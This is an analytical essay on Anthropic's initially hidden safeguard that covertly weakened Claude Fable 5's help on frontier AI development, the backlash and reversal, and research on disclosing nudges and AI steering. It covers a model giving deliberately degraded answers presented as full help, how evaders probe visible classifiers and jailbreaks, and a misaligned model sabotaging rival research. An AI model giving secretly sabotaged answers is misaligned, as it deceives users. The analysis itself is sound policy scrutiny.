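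Anthropic treated requests for help with developing frontier language models differently. These included requests about AI chip design and about systems that spread a model's training over many computers. Anthropic wrote in a paragraph of its 319-page system card that users would not see this safeguard. Fable 5 would keep answering, but Anthropic would make its help less effective by modifying prompts, adding steering vectors (which shift the model's internal activations) or using parameter-efficient fine-tuning. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), quotes more of the paragraph, including the assurance that "Claude will still respond helpfully to user requests."

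Anthropic said it worried that Fable 5 would speed up other developers, who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards, though it admitted it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but it wanted a technical barrier against those most willing to break the terms. According to thezvi, the company later clarified that it was mainly thinking of foreign adversaries, who can ignore its terms and replace a banned account.

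Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026), a widely shared complaint from a software developer, gives the figure as 0.03% of developers, but the original wording, which Willison quotes, refers to traffic. It doesn't specify whether traffic means requests or the amount of text. If it means requests, the safeguard would affect about 300 in every million.

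Even with that average, the rate could be very high for a few customers. Suppose all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, they would account for 0.1% of all requests, and 30% of their requests would be affected. If they sent ten times the average, 3% of their requests would be affected. Anthropic's estimate doesn't include how much traffic these organisations sent, so outsiders can't tell which figure is closer.

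### Two days of protest

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the backlash began within hours and included AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

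On 10 June Anthropic told reporters that it would make the safeguard visible. Its account for developers explained why the company had originally hidden it, in a statement that Willison reproduces. People can probe a visible safeguard, the company said, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could target a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false positives (harmless requests that the classifier flags by mistake). The company concluded that hiding the safeguard "was the wrong tradeoff" and that users should be able to see which safeguards exist and why. It also warned that the visible version would be easier to work around, and that keeping it robust would mean more false positives until the classifiers improved.

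According to the revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 11 June, flagged requests about frontier development in the web, desktop and mobile apps go to the latest Opus model, and the apps tell users which model answered. Through the API, Anthropic blocks these requests by default and returns a category for the refusal. Developers can choose to have another model answer instead, and the response then records the switch.

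Thezvi gave the reversal an A+ and the explanation a B-, because he wanted Anthropic to take more responsibility for how the mistake happened. Willison welcomed the visibility but wanted the company to drop the whole category of refusals. Howard's objection still applies after the change, since Anthropic's own researchers still get better help than their competitors do under a visible fallback.

### Why people who evade a rule differ from people offered a default

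In the experiments on defaults, a notice told people about an option they were free to refuse. They usually chose once, and many had no strong preference. Someone trying to evade a safeguard already knows what they want, so a notice is useful to them mainly because it shows whether an attempt triggered the safeguard. They can try again and share what they learn. An honest user who gets a fallback message is more likely to rephrase the question once or accept the weaker answer.

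A default also succeeds if it changes what people do on average. If a notice leads three more people in a hundred to opt out, the default still works on nearly everyone else. But a safeguard against something dangerous can fail because of one persistent person. Suppose it stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and a better chance if they can learn from their failures. The finding that disclosed defaults work about as well as silent ones is therefore almost no evidence of how well a company's disclosed safeguard will hold up.

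If each flagged request produces a notice, people trying to evade the classifier can gradually learn what it catches. If the safeguard is hidden, they receive a plausible answer and can't easily tell whether they got past the classifier or were given deliberately weakened help. A company that shows notices therefore has to flag a wider range of requests, so that someone who gets just past the classifier still obtains nothing very useful. That wider range inevitably includes more ordinary work.

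This reasoning is sound, but nobody has published a measurement of how much visibility weakened this safeguard. Comparing evasion before and after the change would not isolate that effect, because Anthropic also replaced weakened answers with fallback to another model. Secrecy probably had a limited advantage, since people who train models measure the results. Bad advice might delay a well-equipped lab by weeks, but the lab would have a good chance of discovering it. Any rival who had read the system card would also have reason to check Fable 5's help carefully. The people most likely to trust a weakened answer were those who had not read the card, and many of them were not trying to evade anything.

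Visibility also helps a company find its mistakes. When Anthropic announced the change, it asked users to report wrongly flagged requests through the apps' feedback buttons or an appeal form. Anthropic had expected very few false positives from the hidden safeguard, but that expectation depended on its own testing, because users couldn't report flags they never saw.

### How much doubt a hidden safeguard creates

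Ready runs a small travel app and has trained some of its AI components, including one that ranks search results. Many ordinary software companies now do similar work, and Ready could not tell from the system card where it ended and frontier development began. If Claude gave bad advice about one of these components, Ready would not know whether the model had made a mistake, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden restriction had taken effect.

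A made-up example shows how reasonable that doubt would be. Assume that steered answers are always bad and that 10% of all other answers are bad too. If *s* is the share of a person's requests that the company steers, the chance that a bad answer is a steered one is

*s* / (*s* + 0.10 × (1 − *s*))

At Anthropic's overall steering rate of 0.03%, a million requests would produce 300 steered answers, all bad, and 99,970 bad answers unrelated to steering. Only about 0.3% of the bad answers would be steered. If a specialist had half of 1,000 requests steered, 500 bad answers would come from steering and 50 from other causes, so about 91% of the bad answers would be steered.

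| Share of a person's requests that the company steers (illustration) | Chance that a bad answer is a steered one |
|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 30% | 81% |
| 50% | 91% |

So most users could ignore the possibility of steering, while a specialist would be right to suspect it first. But users don't know which row they are in. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the classifier flags half of their requests and a 90% chance that it flags none. On the same assumptions, they should think a bad answer has about a 34% chance of having been steered, even if the company has never steered any of their requests.

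A reliable notice removes this doubt. If the company marks every steered answer, a bad answer without a mark has some other cause, even for the specialist. The example exaggerates one part of the problem, because a steered answer might often be good enough to use. But the user would then have reason to doubt answers that looked fine.

Thezvi argues that the doubt created by a hidden safeguard does more damage than the extra false positives from a visible one. He imagines that 3% of requests come from people worried about hidden steering, and compares this with a visible safeguard that triggers on 0.3% of requests, ten times Anthropic's estimate. In a million requests, the hidden safeguard would affect 300 and leave people worried about 30,000, while the visible one would openly send 3,000 to Opus 4.8. On these numbers, the hidden safeguard does more harm overall if worrying about an answer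 is more than 9% as bad as getting the weaker model. It could easily be that bad for a programmer who has to recheck an afternoon's work, but not for someone who feels a moment's unease and moves on.

Independent testing shows both the value of a visible fallback and its limits. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Mythos 5 scored 88% on one set of coding tasks. It also disclosed that Fable 5 had fallen back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of trials, so a reader can see that the safeguards may explain some of the gap. With hidden steering, Fable 5 would have looked like a worse model. Even so, *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that professional testers could not readily tell whether they were getting a Mythos-class model or a lesser one. A notice in a chat window doesn't help a tester who runs thousands of prompts through software unless that software also records every switch.

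### A public policy with secret instances

Anthropic published its policy but hid each use of it, an example of second-order publicity, where a company keeps particular acts secret but openly defends the policy of secrecy. To its credit, on the day of release the company named the subject, gave examples, listed possible techniques, estimated how much traffic they would affect and admitted that users would not be told. WhatsApp disclosed nothing comparable about its chatbot's instructions. Critics understood Anthropic's policy well enough to object within hours, so the statement did what the publicity test requires.

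The disclosure was weaker in other respects. Most customers will never read a 319-page technical document, and even Ready, who had read the paragraph, could not tell whether it covered a small company's work. Gutmann and Thompson's conditions for justified secrecy also require that people be able to review the details afterwards. Anthropic promised in the paragraph to make detection more precise, but it didn't offer to notify affected users later or to let an outside reviewer examine a sample of flagged requests. The policy therefore meets the requirement to admit the secrecy but not the requirement to let people check it. Anthropic could have allowed such checks afterwards while keeping the safeguard hidden at the time of use.

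Fraud filters and unannounced inspections are examples of more acceptable secrecy. A bank tells its customers that it screens payments but keeps its criteria secret, because thieves would exploit them. When the filter blocks a payment, though, the customer learns that it failed and can call the bank. A restaurant gets no warning of an inspection but knows when the inspector has arrived. In both cases, the people affected find out when the rule is applied to them. Anthropic's original safeguard would have continued to deceive the user at that point, much as if the bank had displayed "payment sent" and sent only part of the money.

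Some justified secrecy lasts longer. Many countries forbid banks from telling customers that they have been reported for suspected money laundering, because a warning would let criminals move the money. But legislators imposed that rule, and the reports go to a public authority that can check the bank's suspicions. Anthropic wrote its own rule, decided when to apply it and had a commercial interest in slowing the people it applied to.

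The visible safeguard is much more like the fraud filter. Users learn that a fallback has happened and developers learn its category, but Anthropic does not disclose the classifier's exact criteria.

### Was the weakened help deceptive?

A refusal disappoints users, but they know the model won't help with this. If the model instead gives weakened help and presents it as full help, they wrongly believe they got its full help. Similarly, a lawyer who dislikes a client's cause can decline the case, and the client will find someone else. But taking the case and quietly arguing it badly wrongs the client, even if everything the lawyer says in court is true.

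Anthropic could have withheld its help by refusing, which requires no false belief. But to keep users from discovering what the classifier caught, it needed them to mistake weakened answers for ordinary ones. The safeguard therefore worked partly through a false belief, which is a good reason to call it deception.

Announcing the safeguard helped somewhat, because it made the deception less complete and gave people a chance to object. A defender can go further and argue that an announced practice deceives nobody, as with bluffing in poker. But poker players all know that bluffing is part of the game and have agreed to play, whereas most Fable 5 users had probably never heard of the safeguard. Even someone who had read the system card would receive a weakened answer that looked like any other.

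Thezvi, who thought the hidden safeguard was a serious mistake, raises a harder objection to its critics. Every AI company suppresses some outputs in ways users can't see, for instance by training a model to avoid sexual content, and sometimes the company doesn't know everything its training has suppressed. If invisible limits are deceptive, every model on the market is deceptive. But the hidden safeguard differs from these trained limits in kind as well as degree. A model's trained limits are part of what the customer is buying, and customers can discover many of them through use. With the hidden safeguard, Anthropic would have kept the model from giving the better answer it was capable of on a particular request, while letting the user believe the answer was its best effort. Interconnects notes that Fable 5 cost twice as much as the current Opus models, so users would presumably have paid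 that higher price for weakened answers too.

It is unclear how bad the weakened answers were. Willison wrote of a model that "silently corrupts its replies", but Anthropic had announced only that it would limit effectiveness, which might mean fewer good ideas but no deliberate errors. Anthropic also reported, a little worryingly, that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of apparent distress in the model. The version it launched did not increase the signs of distress, but the account doesn't show how accurate that version's answers were.

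The system card also assesses the risk that a misaligned Claude model, one pursuing aims its makers did not intend, might undermine research at other AI developers. A customer who received sabotaged help would have had no way to tell whether it came from a misaligned model or from the company's own policy. Lambert went further in Interconnects, calling any model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned AI". That stretches the usual meaning of the term, since the model would have been doing what its maker wanted, but it describes the customer's position well.

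Deception can sometimes be justified. Few people object to undercover police work against a violent gang, for example. Such cases usually involve a serious and fairly certain harm, a target chosen on good evidence, and no honest method that would work nearly as well. Anthropic was unsure how serious the harm was, and it chose its targets with an automated classifier. It also had an honest alternative, which it adopted within days even though it produced more false positives. The original safeguard's method therefore fails the publicity test, whether or not its aim was good.

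### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

Making the safeguard visible did lead to false positives, and Anthropic has spent much of the time since then trying to reduce them. As of launch, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions had involved no fallback. That figure counts sessions, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.03% of traffic, and it predates the visible safeguard for frontier development. Users still complained that harmless biology questions triggered a fallback to Opus 4.8.

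Anthropic later withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported their return on 1 July with a new classifier. The classifier blocked more than 99% of uses of a jailbreak (a technique for getting round safeguards) that had led the United States to impose export controls. The episode confirms that determined people find ways past safeguards, but not that fallback notices helped them.

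*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company reduced Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August but continued to bar work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve both medicine and weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September reports fewer false positives for the next version, Fable 5.1, than Fable 5 had at launch. The company still chose a wide safety margin for cybersecurity because the new model was more capable, and it expected to keep blocking some harmless requests.

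These changes suggest that many of a visible safeguard's drawbacks can be temporary, because a company can start with a broad classifier and narrow it as it learns which flags were mistaken. But the changes concern biology and cybersecurity. A classifier for frontier AI development might be harder to narrow, since the same code can train a travel app's search tool or a rival's next model.

Fable 5.2, the current version, came out on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes it as having strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Anthropic invites organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos 5.2 instead. Vetting applicants lets the company relax its safeguards for people it has reason to trust, rather than judge everyone by the wording of a request. The announcement's opening description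 doesn't mention the safeguard for frontier AI development, but that alone doesn't show whether Anthropic has dropped it. A developer in Ready's position would want to know before relying on the model.

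## How disclosure changes trust and acceptance

Some users of Fable 5 complained when they saw that a harmless biology question had gone to a weaker model. If Anthropic had made the switch silently, it would have received fewer complaints but treated those users worse. Complaints and approval measure whether people think a practice is legitimate, which can differ from whether it is justified. Shoppers may be happy with an assistant that secretly steers them to the kettle with the highest commission, and bank customers may resent a fraud filter that protects them. Companies still need to know how people react, because users who feel cheated may leave or stop believing accurate answers.

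### Which nudges people approve of

In *Do Europeans Like Nudges?*, Reisch and Sunstein (2016) surveyed nationally representative samples in Denmark, France, Germany, Hungary, Italy and the United Kingdom. Strong majorities supported the kinds of nudge that democratic governments had adopted or were seriously considering, though support was markedly lower in Denmark and Hungary. But people rejected subliminal cinema advertising against smoking and overeating, as well as defaults that would take their money for charity or carbon offsets unless they objected. Americans drew similar distinctions. According to *BE bites*, a column in the trade magazine Research Live, 80% approved of automatic enrolment in a pension plan, while 73% disapproved of a default that would give $50 of a person's tax return to the Red Cross.

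People judged the pension and the Red Cross donation differently even though both use the same technique, so they must have been considering something else too, most likely who ends up with the money. The method also matters to them, since they objected to the cinema campaign despite its healthy aim. If an assistant quietly favoured the house brand, people would probably object to both the method and who benefits, but these surveys didn't cover that case.

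People also tend to prefer influences they can see. In *American attitudes toward nudges*, Jung and Mellers cite earlier findings that people preferred overt nudges to covert ones, and that people who saw a nudge as overt thought their decisions were more "authentic". Jung and Mellers themselves found more support for telling employees about the benefits of a medical plan than for enrolling them in it by default. But these two approaches differ in more than visibility, since an employee who only receives information still has to sign up.

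Patrik Michaelsen of the University of Gothenburg and his colleagues varied the disclosure in three experiments with 1,915 people in total, reported in *Are Default Nudges Deemed Fairer When They Are More Transparent?* People who compared two defaults judged the more transparent one fairer. But when people faced a real choice and saw only one default, transparency made it seem less fair.

The second result is a poor argument against disclosure. People who get no notice can't rate a default lower for an influence they haven't noticed, so their higher ratings partly reflect what they don't know. The side-by-side question comes closer to measuring what people would accept if they understood their options, while the real choice better predicts how they will react in practice. A company could pick whichever format makes its product look better.

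*Are nudges getting a fair shot?* found that people strongly preferred traditional policies to nudges when they saw both, but that this preference was much weaker when they judged each policy separately. A nudge also seemed less paternalistic when judged on its own. Surveys that ask about one nudge at a time may therefore overstate how many people would choose it over the alternatives.

Apparently, no survey of this kind has covered hidden instructions in chatbots. Neumann and colleagues asked people about system prompts, but their sample was too small and too confident in its knowledge of AI to represent the public. A useful survey would ask about specific instructions, such as a ban on weapon recipes or an order not to mention regulators, rather than "hidden instructions" in general, because people probably judge them very differently.

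### Do people feel less free?

Michaelsen's group also asked people how they felt just after making a choice. In the largest experiment, 1,187 people received a 20-cent bonus that they could keep or give to hurricane relief. Some saw the donation preselected, some saw keeping the money preselected, and the rest had to choose with nothing preselected. Half of each group read a notice explaining that the way a choice is set up can influence people, and which way this setup would probably push them.

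| Average rating out of 9 | With the notice | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Felt in control of the decision | 7.84 | 7.99 |
| Felt a threat to their freedom of choice | 2.85 | 2.51 |

Both differences are statistically reliable, but each is less than a fifth of a standard deviation. The notice had no clear effect on whether people objected to the set-up. In an earlier experiment, in which 606 people imagined fitting out a flat, a similar notice had no detectable effect on either feeling. The real money may explain why the results differed, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

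A small rise in perceived threat is little cause for concern, because the notice had just told people that something might influence them, and those who understood it should have reported more influence. In the donation experiment, 47% of those who received the notice failed a question about its content, but perceived threat rose about as much among those who passed.

People's sense of control did not reflect how much the default influenced them. When donating was preselected, 44% of people gave, compared with 26% when keeping the money was preselected, yet the two groups felt about equally in control (7.92 and 7.90). Michaelsen and colleagues suggest that people may have an "autonomy bias", a tendency to see themselves as the source of their actions unless they have strong evidence to the contrary. They also suggest that people may have agreed with the cause and taken the default as advice.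 The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The pooled evidence also suggests that notices change feelings very little. In the 2025 meta-analysis by Bruns and colleagues, 17 effects on negative reactions, such as feeling pressured, averaged 0.05 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.10. Nine effects on opinions of the source averaged 0.13 in favour of disclosure, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.27. So disclosing a default probably does little harm to its designer's reputation and may slightly improve it.

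That calm may be partly due to inattention. Michaelsen's review, *Transparency and Nudging*, cites several studies in which about half of participants or fewer correctly answered simple questions about the nudge. In the Wageningen and Leiden experiments on longer surveys, about a third of people noticed the preselected option when it was not disclosed, and almost 60% did when it was. Many people in the "disclosed" groups thus had not taken in the disclosure, so they had nothing to resent.

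### Reading intentions from a default

People who do notice a default may wonder why someone set it. Krijnen, Tannenbaum and Fox (2018), in *Choice architecture 2.0*, treat a default as part of an implicit social interaction between the chooser and whoever designed the choice. On this account, an employee who finds a pension contribution of 6% already filled in asks, perhaps only half consciously, why the employer chose that figure. She may conclude that experts recommend 6%, or that the employer wants to look generous at little cost. Her choice is then partly a response to the employer, and whether she keeps the default may depend on whether she trusts whoever set it.

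The fairness experiments by Michaelsen's group support the first part of this account, since different default settings gave people different impressions of the designer's intentions. In Steffel and colleagues' experiment, tenants bought fewer premium upgrades after reading what the landlord was trying to do, as the second part predicts. Many people can infer such intentions without a notice. Michaelsen's review describes a study in which 71% of students noticed an undisclosed default, and most of those recognised it as an attempt to influence them.

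Krijnen and colleagues use the Dutch law on organ donation as an example of a default that people interpreted negatively. In 2016 the lower house of the Dutch parliament passed a bill to register adults as donors unless they objected. New registrations of people *refusing* to donate rose sharply, then slowly fell back to their earlier rate over the following months. Krijnen and colleagues think the new system will quite probably increase consent in the long run, but that it would still have been better to prevent the backlash.

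Some of those refusals may have been a protest against a state that seemed to be claiming people's bodies. Others may have come from people who had never wanted to donate. Under the old system they could do nothing, but under the new one silence would count as consent, so they had a practical reason to register a refusal, and the news reminded them to do it. Their refusals would also produce a spike that faded, so the figures don't show how many people took offence.

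This was a reaction to a default that the Dutch government had announced openly. Openness can evidently provoke resistance even to a policy that many people consider justified. A company that measures reactions only in the week after an announcement could easily overestimate how long the resistance will last.

Users can't read anything into a hidden steering default while they don't know about it. If they find out later, they have to interpret both the steering and the company's decision not to mention it. Even a user who would have accepted the steering may blame the company for not disclosing it.

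### The trust people lose by admitting they used AI

The best-known evidence that disclosing AI use can backfire concerns people who use AI in their work. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it. Softer wording, such as saying that a human had reviewed the AI's output, didn't prevent the loss of trust. People who often used AI themselves also lost trust.

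In a follow-up article, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to lower perceived legitimacy. Their example is a manager who announces that she used ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates. Her colleagues may think first that this isn't how hiring is normally done, then that she didn't put in the effort, and finally that the shortlist doesn't reflect her own judgement. In an experiment with short written scenarios, disclosure lowered ratings of typicality, then commitment, then authenticity, and trust fell as a result.

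Very little of this applies to a company disclosing its steering. People who open a chatbot already know that an AI writes the answers, so they have no lost human effort or authenticity to regret. They learn from the disclosure whose interests the answers serve. That could lower trust by much more than 20% if the steering serves the company, or raise it if the company is explaining a sensible precaution. The percentages from Arizona can't be used to predict either reaction.

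One of Schilke's remarks does apply to hidden steering. He told Ober that when people are open about something that reflects badly on them, the penalty for what they reveal may outweigh the credit for being open. A company whose shopping assistant favours the house brand would deserve that penalty. If users trusted the recommendations because they thought the assistant was impartial, a fall in trust corrects their mistake, and the company shouldn't count it as a drawback of transparency.

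The trust penalty may also shrink as AI use becomes ordinary, but Schilke and Reimann say in University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* that nobody knows yet. People can want a disclosure even when it lowers their trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, a study of AI use in news writing, about two-thirds of participants preferred detailed disclosures, and most of those who preferred a single line wanted the details available on demand. The researchers concluded that some AI disclosures reduce trust and others don't.

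### Does being found out cost more than telling?

Schilke told Ober that exposure by a third party is "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned". Companies often hear similar advice, that they should disclose an influence before someone else exposes it. To test this advice, researchers have to compare people who hear about an influence at the start, people who learn of it later and people who never learn of it.

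Michaelsen's group made this comparison for a default, in an experiment whose plans a journal reviewed before the main data collection. The researchers asked online workers to fill in an extra questionnaire for no pay. Three groups saw "I agree" preselected. One of them read a notice about this before choosing, one read it afterwards, and one never saw it. A fourth group saw refusal preselected. Everyone then rated the researchers on seven qualities, including honesty and manipulativeness. The analysis covers 758 people.

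People who learned of the default afterwards rated the researchers 0.43 points lower on a seven-point scale (roughly a third of a standard deviation) than people who had known from the start. They also gave lower ratings than people who never learned of it. Ratings did not detectably differ between those who knew from the start and those who never knew. The researchers had reminded those who knew from the start of the notice just before the ratings, so the late group's lower scores weren't simply due to having read about the default more recently.

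So telling people early earned the researchers no extra goodwill, but it protected them if people were going to find out anyway. But the late group didn't retaliate. They were about as willing as the early group to give their email address for another unpaid study, although the experiment could have missed a drop of up to about eight percentage points. In a related experiment with 415 people, only ten changed their answer to the original request when given the chance.

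These were tiny favours for researchers, and people might act on their lower ratings if a company had cost them money. More than half of those who finished the main experiment were excluded for failing an attention check, so the remaining participants were unusually attentive. The late group also learned of the default from the people who had set it, which may be easier to forgive than exposure by a journalist.

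*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Long, Oyewole and colleagues) tested something closer to exposure. The researchers showed 1,500 American adults four health messages from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Some messages had a label saying that AI had written or edited them, some had a label denying this, and some had no label. A final group saw unlabelled messages and then read that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI for such messages and had decided not to disclose it. As far as the researchers knew, humans had written all the messages.

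People who read about the supposed cover-up rated the CDC's trustworthiness half a point lower, on a seven-point scale, than people who had seen a label from the start. The effect of the early label itself is less clear. Long and colleagues report that disclosure lowered trustworthiness by 0.18 points, but later write that early disclosure didn't affect the source's credibility. The 0.18-point drop may include ratings from the late-disclosure group.

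The early label did make the messages themselves less credible, by 0.18 points, and people learned less from them. The model used by Long and colleagues implies a 17% fall in the *odds* of answering a question correctly, which is a drop of about three percentage points, since people got about 79% of the questions right on average. The paper describes this as retaining 17% less information, which makes the drop sound larger than it was.

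| What people learned | Telling at the start, compared with silence | Learning later, compared with telling at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers had preselected "I agree" (Michaelsen's group) | No detectable difference in ratings | 0.43 points lower out of 7 |
| The CDC had used AI (Long and colleagues) | Between no loss and 0.18 points lower out of 7 | 0.50 points lower out of 7 |
| A person had used AI at work (Schilke and Reimann) | 16% to 20% less trust in three examples | Lower still after exposure by a third party |
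| A company had steered an AI's answers | Unknown | Unknown |

These experiments support the claim that being found out reduces trust more than disclosing does, at least in how people rate the source. But silence may still be better for a company's reputation, because the secret may never come out. If disclosure lowers trust by *t* points, exposure lowers it by *e* points and the chance of exposure is *q*, silence lowers trust by *q* × *e* points on average, which is less than *t* whenever *q* is below *t*/*e*. On the figures least favourable to early disclosure in the CDC experiment, *t* is 0.18 and *e* is 0.68, so silence would lose less trust on average if the chance of exposure were below about 26%. If early disclosure doesn't lower trust, silence has no advantage, whatever the chance of exposure.

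A chatbot may well face a higher risk than that over a few years if it has millions of users, enthusiasts try to extract its system prompt, and staff change jobs. But a company with a well-hidden steering vector could do this calculation and reasonably decide not to disclose it. A duty to disclose can't rest on the fear of being caught, because that fear is weakest where steering is hardest to detect, which is where users most need to be told.

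### Comparing announced and discovered steering

No published experiment seems to have compared announced, discovered and unknown steering of an AI's answers. The public disputes don't provide that comparison either. Anthropic itself announced the policy that led to the protest over Fable 5, while WhatsApp's instructions came out by accident. But the two companies had done such different things that nobody could attribute the difference in reaction to how people found out.

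A good experiment would keep the steering the same and change only how people learn of it. A company or a university could randomly assign people to an unsteered shopping assistant or to one of four groups using the same steered assistant. The first group would not hear about the steering during the study, and the second would see a notice with each answer. A week later, the third would get a message from the company and the fourth would read an independent researcher's report. The late messages should state the same facts in the same words. They should not add that the company had "decided not to disclose", a phrase the CDC experiment included. People who saw the notices should get a reminder before the ratings, as in the experiment on defaults.

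The researchers should run the experiment once with a rule that protects users, such as a fallback for dangerous requests, and once with a rule that earns the company money, because telling people early may preserve trust only when they can accept the reason. If ratings vary about as much as they did in the default experiment, roughly 120 people per group would be enough to detect another gap of 0.43 points. But a company should care more about whether people come back, and detecting a ten-point fall in the share of users who return could take several hundred people per group, as with defaults. The researchers would have to tell the uninformed group about the steering at the end, and that group's reactions would be worth recording too.

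## Choosing, writing and checking a disclosure

How people react to steering depends partly on how they learn about it, and a company controls that only if it tells them itself. It then has to decide what to tell them, where and when. The steps below are listed in the order they are carried out, because a company has to know which filters its product has before it can write an honest notice about them.

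### List every point of steering

To list the hidden steering in a product, a company can follow one request through it and write down each place where somebody can change the words, the model or the answer. Engineers will remember the parts they built, but asking the people who run advertising, customer support and legal affairs can turn up others. WhatsApp spread its chatbot's hidden instructions over 80 help pages, where someone making this list could easily have missed them.

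A company that builds on another company's model also has to separate its own steering from the provider's. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a White House budget office memo on buying AI, lists classifiers, system prompts, fine-tuning, content moderation and filters as controls that such a company may have added. Prompt rewriting, fallback and steering vectors belong on the list too.

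The full list can stay inside the company, so there is no reason to keep it short. The entries to mark are the ones that remove something the user asked for, change which options the user sees, or serve somebody else's interests. These need the most careful disclosure, unlike an instruction to write in full sentences.

Engineers can check the list against a few hundred logged requests drawn at random. For each request, they compare what the user typed with what the model received, and what the model produced with what the user saw. If they find a difference that no entry explains, the list is incomplete. This won't catch a steering vector, which doesn't change the typed text, so they also have to compare the running model's settings with those of an unsteered copy.

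### State the rule, its aim and who set it

Each marked entry needs the plain statement that the publicity test starts from, which covers what triggers the rule, which way it steers the output and why. The company should also say who set the rule. For the shopping assistant that favours the house brand, it could add "Our sales department set this rule."

The reason for the steering is the part of a disclosure that a company will most want to cut. "This assistant may feature our own products" is true, but a shopper could take it to mean that the shop is proud of them. The tenants in Steffel and colleagues' experiment bought fewer premium upgrades once they knew what the landlord was after, so the purpose is worth knowing in the same cases where a company would like to omit it. Companies often have several reasons for a rule and can honestly disagree about which matters most. In that case,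 the disclosure should give the reason without which the company would drop the rule.

Users need to know who set a rule so that they can complain to the right company. If an airline's chatbot won't discuss refunds, a passenger can't tell whether the airline or the model's maker is responsible.

A company can also publish an instruction word for word and still leave people unable to predict its effect. Salvaggio quotes one from DALL·E 3, "Do not create any imagery that would be offensive," and asks to whom it would be offensive. A company can test for this problem by giving the statement to people who have never used the product, along with ten sample requests, and asking which ones the rule would affect. If they do no better than chance, the statement hasn't explained the rule.

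### Choose the form

| Form | Choose it when | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| General notice | The steering affects everyone in much the same way and nobody needs to act on it | Users ask whether a particular answer was affected, and can't find out |
| Published text | The exact wording matters to outsiders, as with instructions on politics | Someone extracts text from the product that the published version lacks |
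| Notice at the time | Knowing would change what the user does with this answer | People dismiss the notice and can't say what it was about |

A company can combine these forms, and usually should when the steering is important. The shopper needs a line beside the kettle because that is where she decides. A consumer group comparing shops needs the published rule rather than thousands of individual lines.

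General notices take little work to write and rarely need changing, so they are easy to overuse. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) concern a different disclosure, that the user is dealing with an AI, but much of their advice applies here too. The Commission considers a notice insufficient if it appears only in terms and conditions or documentation. It also rejects "Services on this website use AI" as too general for a site that offers several services. It recommends placing notices near the box where people type or read, and warns of "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring a message that is always there.

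That habit is the best argument against showing a notice with every small adjustment. Someone who has dismissed forty messages about tone will probably also dismiss one saying that the shop earns a commission. Companies should therefore interrupt people only about steering that is rare or that matters to the decision, and disclose common, minor steering in a fixed place where people can look when they want to.

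### Decide what stays secret and who sees it

The best reason to withhold part of a rule is that publishing it would help people defeat a justified safeguard. Embarrassment isn't a good reason. A claim of trade secrecy needs to cover the particular words withheld, since a competitor gains little from learning, for example, that an assistant must not mention regulators. If a company withholds anything, it should say so publicly, describe the subject of the withheld text and name who outside the company has seen it.

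A hired auditor can start checking a disclosure quickly and will sign a confidentiality agreement, but depends on the company for the next contract. Academic researchers risk less by publishing unfavorable findings, but they work slowly, and some will want to publish more than the company can safely allow. A regulator can compel answers but may lack the staff to read them. A company with a small product could reasonably use only an auditor. A company whose assistant answers political or medical questions for millions of people should also give researchers access.

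Salvaggio takes a similar recommendation from a report on shadow bans by Gabriel Nicholas of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who wanted platforms to disclose hidden moderation, use it sparingly and give independent researchers access to the data. Without access, outsiders have to test the product and guess. Salvaggio found by testing DALL·E 2 that it would draw men kissing men but not women kissing women. OpenAI was probably blocking prompts that might produce pornography, because its training data contained so many sexualised pictures of women. But an outsider could only infer that, and a filter designed to restrict pictures of lesbians would have produced the same results.

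Reviewers should draw their own sample of requests, including some the company did not flag, and see them alongside the secret criteria. The arrangement has failed if reviewers need the company's permission to publish a criticism, or if they have never asked for a change. The secret criteria should have an expiry date, after which the company publishes them unless the reviewers agree that publication would still do harm.

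### Offer a way out or a way to object

An opt-out suits steering that is supposed to benefit the user or that earns the company money. The shop could add a switch labelled "Ignore who makes it". With an opt-out, the company has to maintain and test two versions of its product, and it will lose some sales. But a company that says its customers like the house-brand rule can test that claim by letting them turn it off.

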